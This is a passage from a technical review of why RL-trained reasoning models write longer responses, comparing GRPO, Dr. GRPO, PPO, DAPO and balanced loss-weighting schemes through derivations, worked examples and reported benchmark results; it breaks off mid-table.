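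Dr. GRPO also worked well under a tight limit on answer length. After 27 hours of training on eight chips, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems using at most 3,000 tokens each. Its average across the five benchmarks was 51.4%, up from 38.2% for the untrained model with its best prompt. So a model can improve a great deal without writing the tens of thousands of tokens that DeepSeek allowed.

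Later measurements of GRPO loosely fit the prediction. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *R²PO*, tracked Qwen2.5-3B on grade-school arithmetic problems. Between step 100 and late training, the average right answer went from 211.6 to 212.0 tokens, and the average wrong answer went from 281.2 to 295.3. Wrong answers grew, as predicted, but only by 5%, and the result comes from 100 questions, of which the model probably missed about 20. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base's wrong answers were much longer than its right ones under GRPO's averaging. Hard questions could produce that gap under any loss, since they tend to need more work and yield more wrong answers.

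The bias seems to matter less for accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on right responses with training on wrong ones, then repeated the comparison with Dr. GRPO to check whether the length bias had distorted the results. The accuracy trends stayed the same.

### The same division in PPO code

Liu and colleagues checked five public implementations of PPO and found that all five divide the loss by response length, although PPO's formula does not. Three were general training libraries (TRL, OpenRLHF and verl), and the other two were the code for SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which are replications of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. This division could explain why responses also grew in replications that used PPO, which had made it look as if the choice of algorithm didn't matter.

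Dividing the loss by length is older than GRPO. The team suspects that programmers carried the practice over from pretraining, where it is harmless because software packs text into blocks of a fixed length. In reinforcement learning, however, responses vary in length.

### How PPO can lengthen failed responses

Fatemi and colleagues, at the company Wand AI, agree that the loss drives growth but give a different argument for it, based on how PPO estimates advantages. For a response of $T$ tokens, numbered from 0, PPO usually computes them from the value function's predictions, $V$:

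$$\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

Here $s_t$ is the text before token $t$, and $r_t$ is the reward at that token, which is zero for every token except the last. The difference $\delta_t$ measures how much token $t$ raised the expected reward. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how far back credit for later improvements reaches.

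Now suppose the predictions hardly change from one token to the next. Every $\delta_t$ is then close to zero except the last, which equals the reward minus the final prediction. Call that $R$. The last token gets an advantage of $R$, the token before it $\lambda R$, the one before that $\lambda^2R$, and so on. For a long response these add up to about $R/(1-\lambda)$. Averaging over the response's tokens and reversing the sign gives the loss:

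$$L_{\text{avg}}\approx-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

At the common setting of $\lambda=0.95$, $1/(1-\lambda)$ is 20. A wrong response with $R=-1$ has a loss of 20/1,000 = 0.02 at 1,000 tokens and 20/4,000 = 0.005 at 4,000. For right responses with $R=+1$, the losses at the same lengths are −0.02 and −0.005. Training minimizes the loss, so Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favors long responses when the model fails and short ones when it succeeds.

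In this account, responses grow longer before the model becomes more accurate. A model that keeps failing writes longer responses, some of those happen to reach a right answer, and training then reinforces them. This would explain why accuracy and length rise together without assuming that the model learned to think longer because doing so helped.

The formula leaves out an error of up to $\varepsilon/(1-\lambda)$, where $\varepsilon$ here is the largest change in the value function's prediction from one token to the next. The effect of length is certain to outweigh this error only if $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $|R|/T$, which is 0.00025 for a wrong response of 4,000 tokens. Real predictions probably change by more than that when the model finds a mistake. The errors may partly cancel, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

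Fatemi and colleagues also used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, on four olympiad problems it never solved. Every response scored −0.5, yet responses grew longer, and the loss fell as they grew. When the team used sets of four AIME problems that the model solved 16% to 38% of the time, responses got shorter as accuracy rose, under both PPO and GRPO.

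In GRPO training on unsolvable problems, by contrast, every advantage was zero. Only the penalty for drifting from the reference model remained, and responses fell to fewer than 80 tokens.

### Why a smaller loss is not a preference

The run on unsolvable problems shows that responses can grow even when there are no correct answers to reinforce. The falling loss is much weaker evidence about why they grow, because under the formula above, the average loss shrinks when failed responses get longer for any reason.

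A deeper problem with this view is that even if long wrong answers have a smaller loss, it doesn't follow that training favors them. The optimizer uses the gradient to change the probabilities of tokens that the model has already sampled. The length of each response is fixed by then, so the optimizer can't reduce the loss by making a response longer. The size of the loss also doesn't always show whether the model is learning. At the start of an update, every probability ratio is 1, and the advantages in the four-response example add up to 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. GRPO's loss, leaving out the drift penalty, is therefore exactly zero, but the model still learns because the gradient isn't zero.

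The conclusion about PPO also holds for individual tokens. At the point where C writes up its answer and D writes "Wait", C's last token gets the full penalty of −1 if C ends there. D's "Wait" comes 3,000 tokens before the end, so its penalty is scaled by 0.95^3000, which is effectively zero. PPO therefore discourages stopping and barely affects "Wait". This would happen even if the code never divided by length, so fixing that division wouldn't remove the effect. For right answers the effect reverses, and the model learns to stop.

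This happens only if the value function keeps mispredicting the outcome. If it correctly predicted failure on the unsolvable problems, $R$ would be zero and the loss would no longer favor long wrong answers. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the value function lags because its training discourages large changes from its earlier predictions.

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 would also remove the difference, since both tokens would receive the full penalty. In *DeepSeek-R1*, PPO did badly at the default $\lambda=0.95$ but nearly caught up with GRPO when $\lambda$ was set to 1. DeepSeek compared accuracy, not length, but fading credit is a plausible reason for the poor result, since at 0.95 a token 100 places before the end gets 0.6% of the final credit. Fatemi and colleagues still recommend keeping $\lambda$ below 1, because at 1 the value function's errors can add up over the whole response.

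Another of their theorems shows that GRPO's loss falls when the token that ends a wrong response becomes less likely, or when the token that ends a right one becomes more likely. They take this to mean that failure encourages length. But the same is true of every other token, including each "Wait" that prolonged a wrong response. If every sampled token is penalized equally, the effects cancel out on average, by the identity that justifies the baseline. The balance between stopping and continuing changes only if the penalties are unequal, and GRPO makes them unequal by dividing by length.

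That also answers Fatemi and colleagues' objection to Liu and colleagues, which is that a longer response has more terms in its sum as well as a larger number to divide by. This is true of the loss, since C and D contribute equally to it, but not of the individual token where the two responses diverge. In their own analysis of right answers, Fatemi and colleagues compare the first tokens of a short and a long response, and find that the short response's token usually gets the stronger push because of the division.

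*Cliff* (2026) argues that GRPO lengthens responses only when right answers are longer than wrong ones, so a model can't gain by padding. The argument adds up the advantages of all tokens in the group, which in the example gives 500 + 1,000 − 1,000 − 4,000 = −3,500, a push toward shorter responses. But this sum counts each token's full advantage, whereas GRPO originally divided it by response length. With that division, every group would add up to zero, so the sum could not detect the bias.

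### How much of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's growth this explains

The bias could have affected DeepSeek-R1-Zero only if DeepSeek's code divided the loss by answer length, and the company's papers don't settle whether it did. The formulas in *DeepSeekMath* and *DeepSeek-R1* don't match, and the inconsistency continues in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

| DeepSeek paper | Divides by response length | Divides by standard deviation |
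|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | yes | yes |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | no | yes |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | no | yes |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | yes | no |

Read literally, the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does not have the length bias, because the gradient of its whole-response ratio is a sum over tokens, not divided by length. But DeepSeek had printed the same formula before it published *DeepSeek-R1*, so it may be shorthand rather than a change for the new model. *DeepSeek-R1* also warns that a low clipping limit can cut off gradients "for a significant number of tokens", which suggests that the code clipped each token separately, as in the original version. By late 2025 DeepSeek had dropped the division by the standard deviation, as Liu and colleagues recommended, but its published formula still divided by length.

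The choice of algorithm could also affect length because PPO subtracts a per-token drift penalty from the reward and GRPO does not. If the penalty averaged 0.0001 per token, response A would lose 0.05 points and response D 0.4, a large deduction when a right answer earns 1. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, which reset the drift to zero each time. These choices removed a restraint on length, but they don't explain why responses grew longer.

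DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answer lengths are the best available test of this view. If dividing by length were the main cause of the growth, wrong answers should have grown much more than right ones, because the division favors short right answers. Liu and colleagues found that both grew about eightfold. Wrong answers were 1.67 times as long as right ones in the base model and 1.65 times as long after training. The questions that the trained model still got wrong were probably harder, which should have widened the gap even without any bias.

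Two things weaken this result. The team left out responses that hit the length limit, which may have included the longest failures. And the same policy produces both right and wrong answers, so a habit that training reinforces in failed attempts could spread to successful ones. The controlled experiments used models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has 671 billion. The bias may well have lengthened some of that model's wrong answers, but it doesn't explain well why right answers became eight times as long.

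## Third view: habits learned on hard problems spread to easy ones

A model answers every question with the same weights. If training makes it more likely to write "wait" on an olympiad problem, "wait" may also become more likely during a simple sum. On this view, training rewards checking and hesitation on hard questions, and the model then repeats them on easy ones, where there is usually nothing to fix.

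A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that after finishing a solution, a model writes "wait" 50% of the time on a hard question and 10% of the time on an easy one. Each "wait" starts another 200 tokens of checking, after which the model faces the same choice again. On average, this adds 200 tokens on the hard question and 22 on the easy one. Suppose training on hard questions then raises the log-odds of "wait" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of anything else) by 1 on all questions. The probabilities become 73% and 23%, and the average additions become 544 and 60 tokens. Both additions are 2.7 times as large, although the model gained nothing from the change on the easy question.

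### Growth on questions the model already solves

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, looked for this effect on questions where GRPO has no direct way to cause it. Every sampled response to these questions was already correct at the start of training, so the advantages were zero. The team had also left out the drift penalty, so the questions contributed nothing to the update. Responses still grew longer, on both training and test questions. They also grew longer when the team trained the same base model to imitate written solutions.

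This is close to proof that length spreads from one question to another in reinforcement learning. If a question contributes no gradient, any change in the responses to it must come from updates on other questions. A training question whose responses were all correct could still contribute later, since a single failure would produce nonzero advantages, but the test questions were never used in an update.

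The result doesn't explain why the other questions made responses longer. Checking may have earned rewards on those questions, or GRPO's division by length may have favored long wrong answers, as Liu and colleagues argue. A habit of writing long responses could spread just as easily in the second case. So this view is compatible with a biased loss, but it still needs an explanation for why responses grow on hard questions.

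Wu and colleagues think the habit is using words such as "wait" and "however", which often begin a new stretch of reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the model used more of these words both on test questions it always solved and on those it solved less than 60% of the time, though the increase was larger on the hard ones. This evidence is weaker because the team, like DeepSeek, counted words without adjusting for response length. Their list of about 50 words also includes "then", "so" and "therefore", which are common in worked solutions.

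### Cutting the longest correct answers

The team then tried to reverse the habit. Their method, Dynamic Outlier Truncation, leaves a group of responses alone unless all of them are correct. In an all-correct group, it computes a cutoff from the response lengths:

$$T=\text{mean}(L_1,\dots,L_G)+3\,\text{std}(L_1,\dots,L_G)$$

It cuts any response that exceeds $T$ by at least 32 tokens, then scores the shortened text again. If the cut removes the final answer, the response gets 0.

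Say 31 correct responses have 1,000 tokens each and one has 5,000. The mean is 1,125, the standard deviation is about 696, and the cutoff is about 3,200. Without the cutoff, every response has an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. With it, the long response loses its ending and scores 0. Its advantage falls to −5.57, which strongly discourages that response, while each of the others gets +0.18.

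This tests the view because the method never cuts a response to a question that the model sometimes gets wrong. If easy and hard questions shared no habits, responses to hard questions should stay the same length. Wu and colleagues applied it to three models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, using 32 responses per question and a cap of about 8,000 or 4,000 tokens during training. At test time they allowed 32,768 tokens. The results on AIME 2024 were:

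| Parameters | Before | After, 8K cap | After, 4K cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 30.0%, 15,498 tokens | 52.2%, 5,151 tokens | 43.1%, 3,342 tokens |
| 7 billion | 55.1%, 13,088 tokens | 62.6%, 4,903 tokens | 54.8%, 2,958 tokens |
| 32 billion | 72.4%, 10,299 tokens | 73.2%, 4,151 tokens | 65.3%, 2,622 tokens |

With the 8K cap, the largest model used 60% fewer tokens and was slightly more accurate. With the 4K cap, its accuracy fell 7 points, so that cap removed reasoning it needed.

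Most of the shortening came from something other than truncation. The team retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter model several times, changing one part of the method each time:

| Version, 8K cap | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 52.2% | 5,151 |
| No truncation | 51.5% | 6,879 |
| Truncation in every group | 47.8% | 5,071 |
| No extra regularization | 47.9% | 6,057 |

Without truncation, responses still fell from 15,498 tokens to 6,879, which is 83% of the total reduction. The cap is the most likely cause. The original model's responses to these problems averaged almost twice the cap, so many of its long attempts at hard training questions would have scored 0. The regularization also matters, since removing it lengthened responses and lowered accuracy by 4 points. It restrains the tokens whose probabilities are changing most sharply. Without it, the model soon became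 nearly certain whether to write its reflective words and stopped exploring.

Truncation itself shortened AIME responses by a quarter, from 6,879 tokens to 5,151, with about the same accuracy, although it changed fewer than 0.5% of the training responses. This supports the idea of a shared habit, though the effect is much smaller than the headline figures suggest. On AMC, an easier competition, the reduction was 35%, which also fits, since easier questions should have more waste to remove. Truncating every group shortened responses barely any further and lowered accuracy, so long responses do seem to be useful on questions the model hasn't mastered.

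A later run with Qwen3-4B depends less on the cap. With a cap of about 32,000 tokens, average length fell by 20% on AIME 2024 and by 58% on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, and accuracy rose slightly on both. But the team doesn't report results for this run without truncation.

The change also carried over to other subjects. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on mathematics, but its responses to the general requests in AlpacaEval 2.0 shrank from 9,493 tokens to 2,812 with the 8K cap. Whether the same would happen in the strongest models is unclear. Wu and colleagues expect little gain from using the method on models such as DeepSeek-V3.2, because these have already had so much training that their responses to public training questions hardly vary.

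### Changing the mix of easy and hard problems

If hard problems teach long responses, adding easier problems should shorten the responses. But developers often filter out questions that a model always solves, leaving those that tend to need more reasoning. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*, suspected that this teaches models to treat longer thinking as better thinking. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on a set with a large share of problems that it usually, but not always, solved.

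After 1,050 steps, the average response on AIME 2025 had fallen from 21,090 tokens to 10,604. Accuracy, measured with a limit of 42,000 tokens per response, also fell from 73.3% to 60.0%. Another 255 steps on harder problems brought accuracy back to 70.0%, one problem short of the original score, with responses averaging 9,368 tokens.

Two results count against this view. Responses kept shrinking in the second stage, when the problems got harder. And on GSM-Plus, a set of grade-school problems, responses went from 1,792 tokens to 2,124 and then to 1,893, so the model ended up writing slightly more where waste should be easiest to remove. The cap on response length may explain both results. More than 15% of responses hit the cap of about 16,000 tokens early in training, which would shorten long responses to hard questions and leave short responses to easy ones alone. Bounhar and colleagues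 compare the trained model with its starting point, not with a second run on hard problems alone, so the contribution of the easy problems is unknown.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports experiments that trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on problems it had solved in all, some or none of eight attempts. Training on the easy problems led to shorter responses, as this view predicts. Training on the hard ones strengthened internal patterns linked to connecting phrases and other filler, but weakened many of those linked to reasoning.

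Training on a hard problem can also make responses shorter. In one case, a model was trained only on a geometry question that it occasionally got right by writing "40" with no working. After 58 steps, its average response length had dropped from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH-500 had dropped from 65.0% to 48.4%. The model got worse at hundreds of questions outside its training because it had learned to guess. Training on hard problems spreads whatever behavior earned a reward, so it spreads long reasoning only if that is how the model got the answer.

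In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct also gradually became less accurate on easy MATH problems while it trained on hard ones. This result shows interference between difficulty levels in accuracy, but it doesn't show that responses to easy problems grew longer.

### Why extra tokens are free

The spread of habits from hard problems explains why models check their answers to easy questions, but not why training fails to remove that checking. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the checking persists because the reward counts correctness and ignores how much text the model generates. In the paper's example, Qwen3-4B used 853 tokens to decide whether 3.8 or 3.11 is larger. GPT-4o, which doesn't write a long chain of thought first, used 13.

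Suppose a model could stop at any of six lengths on a question. The table below gives its chance of success at each length, and the other columns show the expected reward minus a penalty for each token.

| Tokens | Chance of being right (no price) | Price 0.000001 | Price 0.00002 | Price 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.696 | 0.660 |
| 500 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.890 | **0.800** |
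| 1,000 | 0.950 | 0.949 | **0.930** | 0.750 |
| 2,000 | **0.960** | **0.958** | 0.920 | 0.560 |
| 4,000 | **0.960** | 0.956 | 0.880 | 0.160 |
| 8,000 | **0.960** | 0.952 | 0.800 | −0.640 |

Without a length penalty, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor any of these lengths. A penalty of a millionth of a point per token is enough to make 2,000 tokens the best choice, with no loss of accuracy. Higher penalties reduce the best length to 1,000 and then 500 tokens, and accuracy falls. In general, the best length is the point where one more token would increase the chance of success by as much as the penalty for that token.

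Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version. They use a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, which acts much like a small price per token. If a policy $\pi$ succeeds with probability $p(\pi)$ and its successful responses average $L(\pi)$ tokens, its expected reward is approximately

$$J_\gamma(\pi)\approx p(\pi)\left[1-(1-\gamma)\left(L(\pi)-1\right)\right]$$

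At $\gamma=1$ the length term disappears, and only accuracy counts. For any finite set of policies, when $\gamma$ is below 1 but close enough to it, the best policy has the highest accuracy in the set and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful responses.

For long responses, the discount factor must be very close to 1 to be "close enough." At 0.999, a policy that always succeeds after 3,000 tokens gets a lower expected discounted reward (about 0.05) than one that succeeds only a tenth of the time after 300 tokens (about 0.07), so the discount does much more than break ties. This could be another reason discounting held back the Open-Reasoner-Zero models.

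Ayoub and colleagues also found that discounting shortened responses to grade-school problems by 22% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 13% for Llama 3 8B-Instruct, at practically the same accuracy. Without discounting, these models averaged only 218 and 125 tokens, so even short responses can contain unneeded tokens.

The argument explains well why waste persists, but not why responses grow. If responses of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens get the same reward, the reward doesn't favor the longer one. Something else has to lengthen responses, such as a habit spreading from hard questions, and the reward then does nothing to shorten them. Bounhar and colleagues propose that responses grow because a model can make itself surer of its final answer by writing more, since seeing another token can't, averaged over responses, increase the uncertainty about that answer. But a model can become surer of a wrong answer,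 and only right answers get a reward.

### Habits copied from training examples

Many reasoning models get their style by imitating another model's chains of thought, either before reinforcement learning or without any. Imitation could pass on the habit directly. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on just 50 responses from DeepSeek-R1, and it began to write longer answers even to ordinary grade-school questions. When they tested larger models on such questions, GPT-4o averaged 212 tokens and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 246. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,226, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained only to imitate it averaged 519.

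Mistral saw the same trade-off while developing its Ministral 3 models. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), adding more long chains of thought to the supervised training data raised scores in science and mathematics. The added data also produced so much reflection, internal monologue and backtracking that Mistral considered the result unnatural for a general chat model.

This evidence shows that long reasoning is easy to copy and can spread without a biased reinforcement learning loss. It supports less strongly the idea that the habit comes from hard questions. If the examples include long responses to easy questions, the student is only copying its teacher. As a remedy, *NaturalThoughts* (2025) mixes examples that contain the teacher's full reasoning with examples that contain only its final answer. Students trained on this mixture used fewer tokens for the accuracy they reached.

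### Do models adjust to difficulty?

Any spread of habits from hard problems to easy ones is partial. A model uses the same weights for every question, but it can still treat questions differently because the probability of each token depends on the question. Before Bounhar and colleagues retrained it, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 averaged 1,792 tokens on grade-school problems and about sixteen times as many, 29,642, on the hardest olympiad problems.

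*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) surveys research on what happens inside these models. Some studies found that models encode a problem's difficulty in their early layers and reflect more on harder problems, though not always by the right amount. Others found that length often depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data rather than on how much computation it needs. Some easy questions may therefore get long answers because they differ from the training data, rather than because of habits learned on hard problems.

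The habit may also have a benefit that is hard to see in any one response. The same survey describes an experiment in which training on reflective examples made a model's first answer more accurate, even though the reflection that followed rarely changed that answer. A student model could therefore benefit from training on long examples and still waste tokens by copying their style.

Removing the habit everywhere seems risky, too. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) studies models trained to match the predictions they make when shown extra information, such as a solution. After this training, words such as "check" and "verify" fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens across five models and three hard mathematics competitions. Because this is a rate, shorter responses don't fully explain the drop. The models also did worse after training when they had a large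 token budget. The loss of these words may not have caused the decline, but under this view, checking should be useful on competition problems.

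## Whether any way of weighting long and short answers is neutral

If GRPO's loss makes wrong answers longer, correcting the loss should stop that growth. Dr. GRPO corrects the loss by removing the division by answer length, but long answers then have more total weight than short ones. Other researchers have proposed different corrections and disagree about which imbalance to fix.

### Averaging over every token

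*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and partner universities, introduced the best-known alternative. Its loss adds up the terms of every token in the group and divides by the group's total number of tokens:

$$\mathcal J_{\text{DAPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1N\sum_{i,t}\phi_{i,t}\right]$$

Here $N$ is the group's total number of tokens, and $\phi_{i,t}$ is the usual clipped term for the $t$-th token of response $i$.

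The DAPO paper argues that GRPO gave tokens in long, good answers so little influence that the model struggled to learn from them. It also argues that GRPO too weakly punished the gibberish and repetition often found in very long answers, which led to an unhealthy rise in both response length and entropy (the randomness of the model's choices).

In the example with four responses, every token now has a weight of +1/6,500 or −1/6,500. D's "Wait" gets the same penalty as the token where C starts to write up its answer, so the weighting no longer favors continuing. But the two wrong answers contain 5,000 of the 6,500 tokens, so they account for 77% of the total weight, and D alone accounts for 62%.

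It is hard to tell from DAPO's own results how much the averaging rule matters for accuracy. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B and added its techniques one at a time, raising accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 50%. The new averaging rule raised it from 41% to 42%, a gain of about a third of a problem on a 30-problem exam. Responses still got longer under the rule, but the team kept it because training was more stable and length grew "more healthily".

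Some code also differs from DAPO's formula. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives a version that divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch rather than in one question's group. DAPO's formula gives a token in a group of 500-token answers eight times the weight of a token in a group of 4,000-token answers, while the batch version weights them equally.

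### Balancing right answers against wrong ones

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, object that DAPO's rule lets answer length decide how much right and wrong answers count. If $k$ of $G$ responses are right, DAPO's objective for the group is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\left(\bar T_+\,\bar\delta_+-\bar T_-\,\bar\delta_-\right)$$

Here $\bar T_+$ and $\bar T_-$ are the average lengths of right and wrong answers, and $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ are the averages of their per-token terms without the advantage. In the example, the lengths are 750 and 2,500, so the wrong answers count 3.3 times as much as the right ones. Under GRPO's averaging, $\bar T_+$ and $\bar T_-$ drop out of the formula, but each token in a long answer counts for less than a token in a short one.

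Their balanced rule averages over all tokens of the right answers, does the same for the wrong answers, and combines the two averages according to the number of answers in each set:

$$\mathcal J_{\text{BA}}(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac kG\cdot\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\sum_t\phi_{i,t}+\frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{i\,\text{wrong}}\sum_t\phi_{i,t}\right]$$

$N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of tokens in right and wrong answers. The table shows each response's share of the total weight in the example.

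| Rule | A (right, 500) | B (right, 1,000) | C (wrong, 1,000) | D (wrong, 4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| DAPO and Dr. GRPO | 8% | 15% | 15% | 62% |
| Balanced | 17% | 33% | 10% | 40% |

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B with each kind of averaging for 500 steps on two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris. They kept the rest of the DAPO method the same. The next table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, at its peak and at the end of training.

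| Model and training set | Per response (GRPO) | Per token (DAPO) | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8% → 34.5% | 36.0% → 33.6% | 36.3% → 34.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5% → 44.8% | 48.8% → 43.6% | 49.3% → 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1% → 31.7% | 35.4% → 32.9% | 34.2% → 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1% → 46.1% | 48.4% → 43.5% | 48.8% → 46.4% |

Averaged over the four settings, the peaks are nearly equal, at 41.9%, 42.1% and 42.2%. At the end of training, the balanced rule beat the better of the other two by 2.1 points in one setting and by 0.3 in each of two others, and trailed it by 0.2 in the fourth. The paper gives no error bars, so only the 2.1-point lead and the late drop of nearly 5 points under per-token averaging on Polaris look large enough to take seriously. Either could still come from an unlucky run.

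According to Huang and colleagues, per-token averaging does better when lengths vary a lot, and per-response averaging does better when wrong answers are much longer than right ones. Lengths varied more for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the gap between wrong and right answers was bigger for Qwen3-1.7B, which fits most of the table. But they are explaining one difference between two models that also differ in size and had different length caps (2,048 and 8,192 tokens).

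The team also shows that the loss stays far above zero under DAPO's per-token averaging but close to zero under GRPO's rule and the balanced one. This gap reflects only the lengths of the answers, so it isn't evidence of harm. In the example, the loss at the start of an update is (5,000 − 1,500)/6,500 = 0.54 under DAPO's rule and exactly zero under the other two.

### The same balance from a different baseline

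The imbalance in DAPO's rule doesn't by itself teach the model the wrong thing. Suppose each token of a right answer gets a weight of $u$ and each token of a wrong one gets $-v$, whatever the answer's length. A choice that leads to a right answer with probability $a$ then gets an average push of $au-(1-a)v$. If stopping succeeds with probability $a_s$ and continuing with probability $a_c$, the difference between their pushes is

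$$(a_s-a_c)(u+v)$$

This always favors the choice that succeeds more often. If $u$ and $v$ are treated as fixed, DAPO's rule and the balanced rule both pass this test. GRPO fails it because a token's weight depends on the length of the particular answer it appears in.

What the balanced rule changes is mostly the noise. You can get the same effect by keeping equal token weights and subtracting a different baseline, the average reward weighted by length:

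$$B_L=\frac{\sum_i|o_i|\,r_i}{\sum_i|o_i|}=\frac{500+1{,}000}{6{,}500}\approx0.23$$

Each token of a right answer now gets +0.77 and each token of a wrong one −0.23. These add up to about +1,154 over the right answer's 1,500 tokens and −1,154 over the wrong answer's 5,000. The balanced rule also weights right and wrong tokens in a ratio of 10 to 3, and when rewards are 1 or 0, the two methods give the same ratio in every group. A baseline computed from other responses doesn't change the average gradient, so balancing right against wrong this way needn't introduce a bias.

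Large-scale training now uses a baseline of this kind. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) presents a coding model trained from the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. The company has used a length-weighted baseline since an earlier model, SWE-1.6, and reports that it "significantly stabilizes training". If its weighting is the one above, the baseline would help by shrinking the advantages of very long failures, which otherwise dominate an update.

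However, balancing the pushes across all tokens creates a net push on some of them. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) show that unequal weights bias the gradient on opening tokens that the responses share. If all four responses begin with "Let's start by", that phrase can't explain why two failed. With equal weights, the pushes on it cancel, since 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. The balanced rule leaves a net push of 2/3,000 − 2/10,000, or about +0.0005, and GRPO leaves about +0.0004. With the balanced rule, these net pushes should roughly cancel over many groups, but they add noise to each group's gradient.

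### Why no weighting by length can satisfy both demands

*On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that no weighting based on length can both keep the gradient unbiased and give every response equal influence regardless of its length.

Responses A and B are enough to show why. Let $w(L)$ be the factor that multiplies the advantage at every token of a response of length $L$. Both responses are right, so moving probability from A to B leaves the success rate unchanged. An update that follows the gradient of the success rate must therefore treat their log-probabilities alike. The log-probability of a response is a plain sum over its tokens, so each token of A must count as much as each token of B:

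$$w(500)=w(1{,}000)$$

Equal influence means that the totals match:

$$500\,w(500)=1{,}000\,w(1{,}000)$$

Both equations can hold only if the weights are zero. The same argument applies to C and D, so choosing another baseline doesn't help.

A single family of weights, $w(L)=L^{\alpha-1}$, covers the main options. A response's total weight is then $L\cdot L^{\alpha-1}=L^\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | Weight per token | D's total weight relative to A's | Method |
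|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1/L$ | 1 | GRPO |
| 1/2 | $1/\sqrt L$ | 2.8 | a compromise |
| 1 | constant | 8 | Dr. GRPO |

At $\alpha=0$, every response has equal influence, but the gradient is biased. At $\alpha=1$, the gradient is unbiased (ignoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation), but long responses have more influence. Intermediate values have some of both problems. DAPO's rule gives responses within a group the same relative weights as Dr. GRPO does. The balanced rule also gives those relative weights, but only among the right answers and, separately, among the wrong ones.

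Total weight overstates a long response's effect on the update, because the gradients of its tokens partly cancel. For tokens sampled from the current policy, these gradients are uncorrelated on average. If they are also about the same size, their sum grows roughly with the square root of length, so D's would be about 2.8 times the size of A's at $\alpha=1$. The larger contribution from long responses still makes the overall gradient noisier, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as reducing bias but increasing variance. With few samples per step, a slightly biased but less noisy update could well train a better model.

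The argument from A and B also assumes that the model can change the two probabilities independently. Schwab (2026) notes in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* that Ding and colleagues' results depend on assumptions about what the policy can represent.

### When dividing by length still improves the policy

A biased update can still raise the success rate, provided that it points at least partly in the direction of the true gradient. Schwab worked out when this happens. Let $S$ be the gradient of a response's log-probability and $B$ the baseline. Dividing by length turns the average update into

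$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{r-B}{L}\,S\right]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E\left[\frac rL\right]-B\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E\left[\frac1L\right]$$

The first term raises the reward per token, which favors short correct answers. The second lowers the average of $1/L$, which favors long answers, whether or not they are correct. Without the division by $L$, the second term would be the gradient of a constant, which is zero, so the baseline favors longer answers only because of the division.

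Schwab then constructed a case in which the update makes the policy worse. On one question, the policy has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Steps | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long failure | 100 | 10% |
| Short success | 1 | 10% |
| Long success | 100 | 80% |

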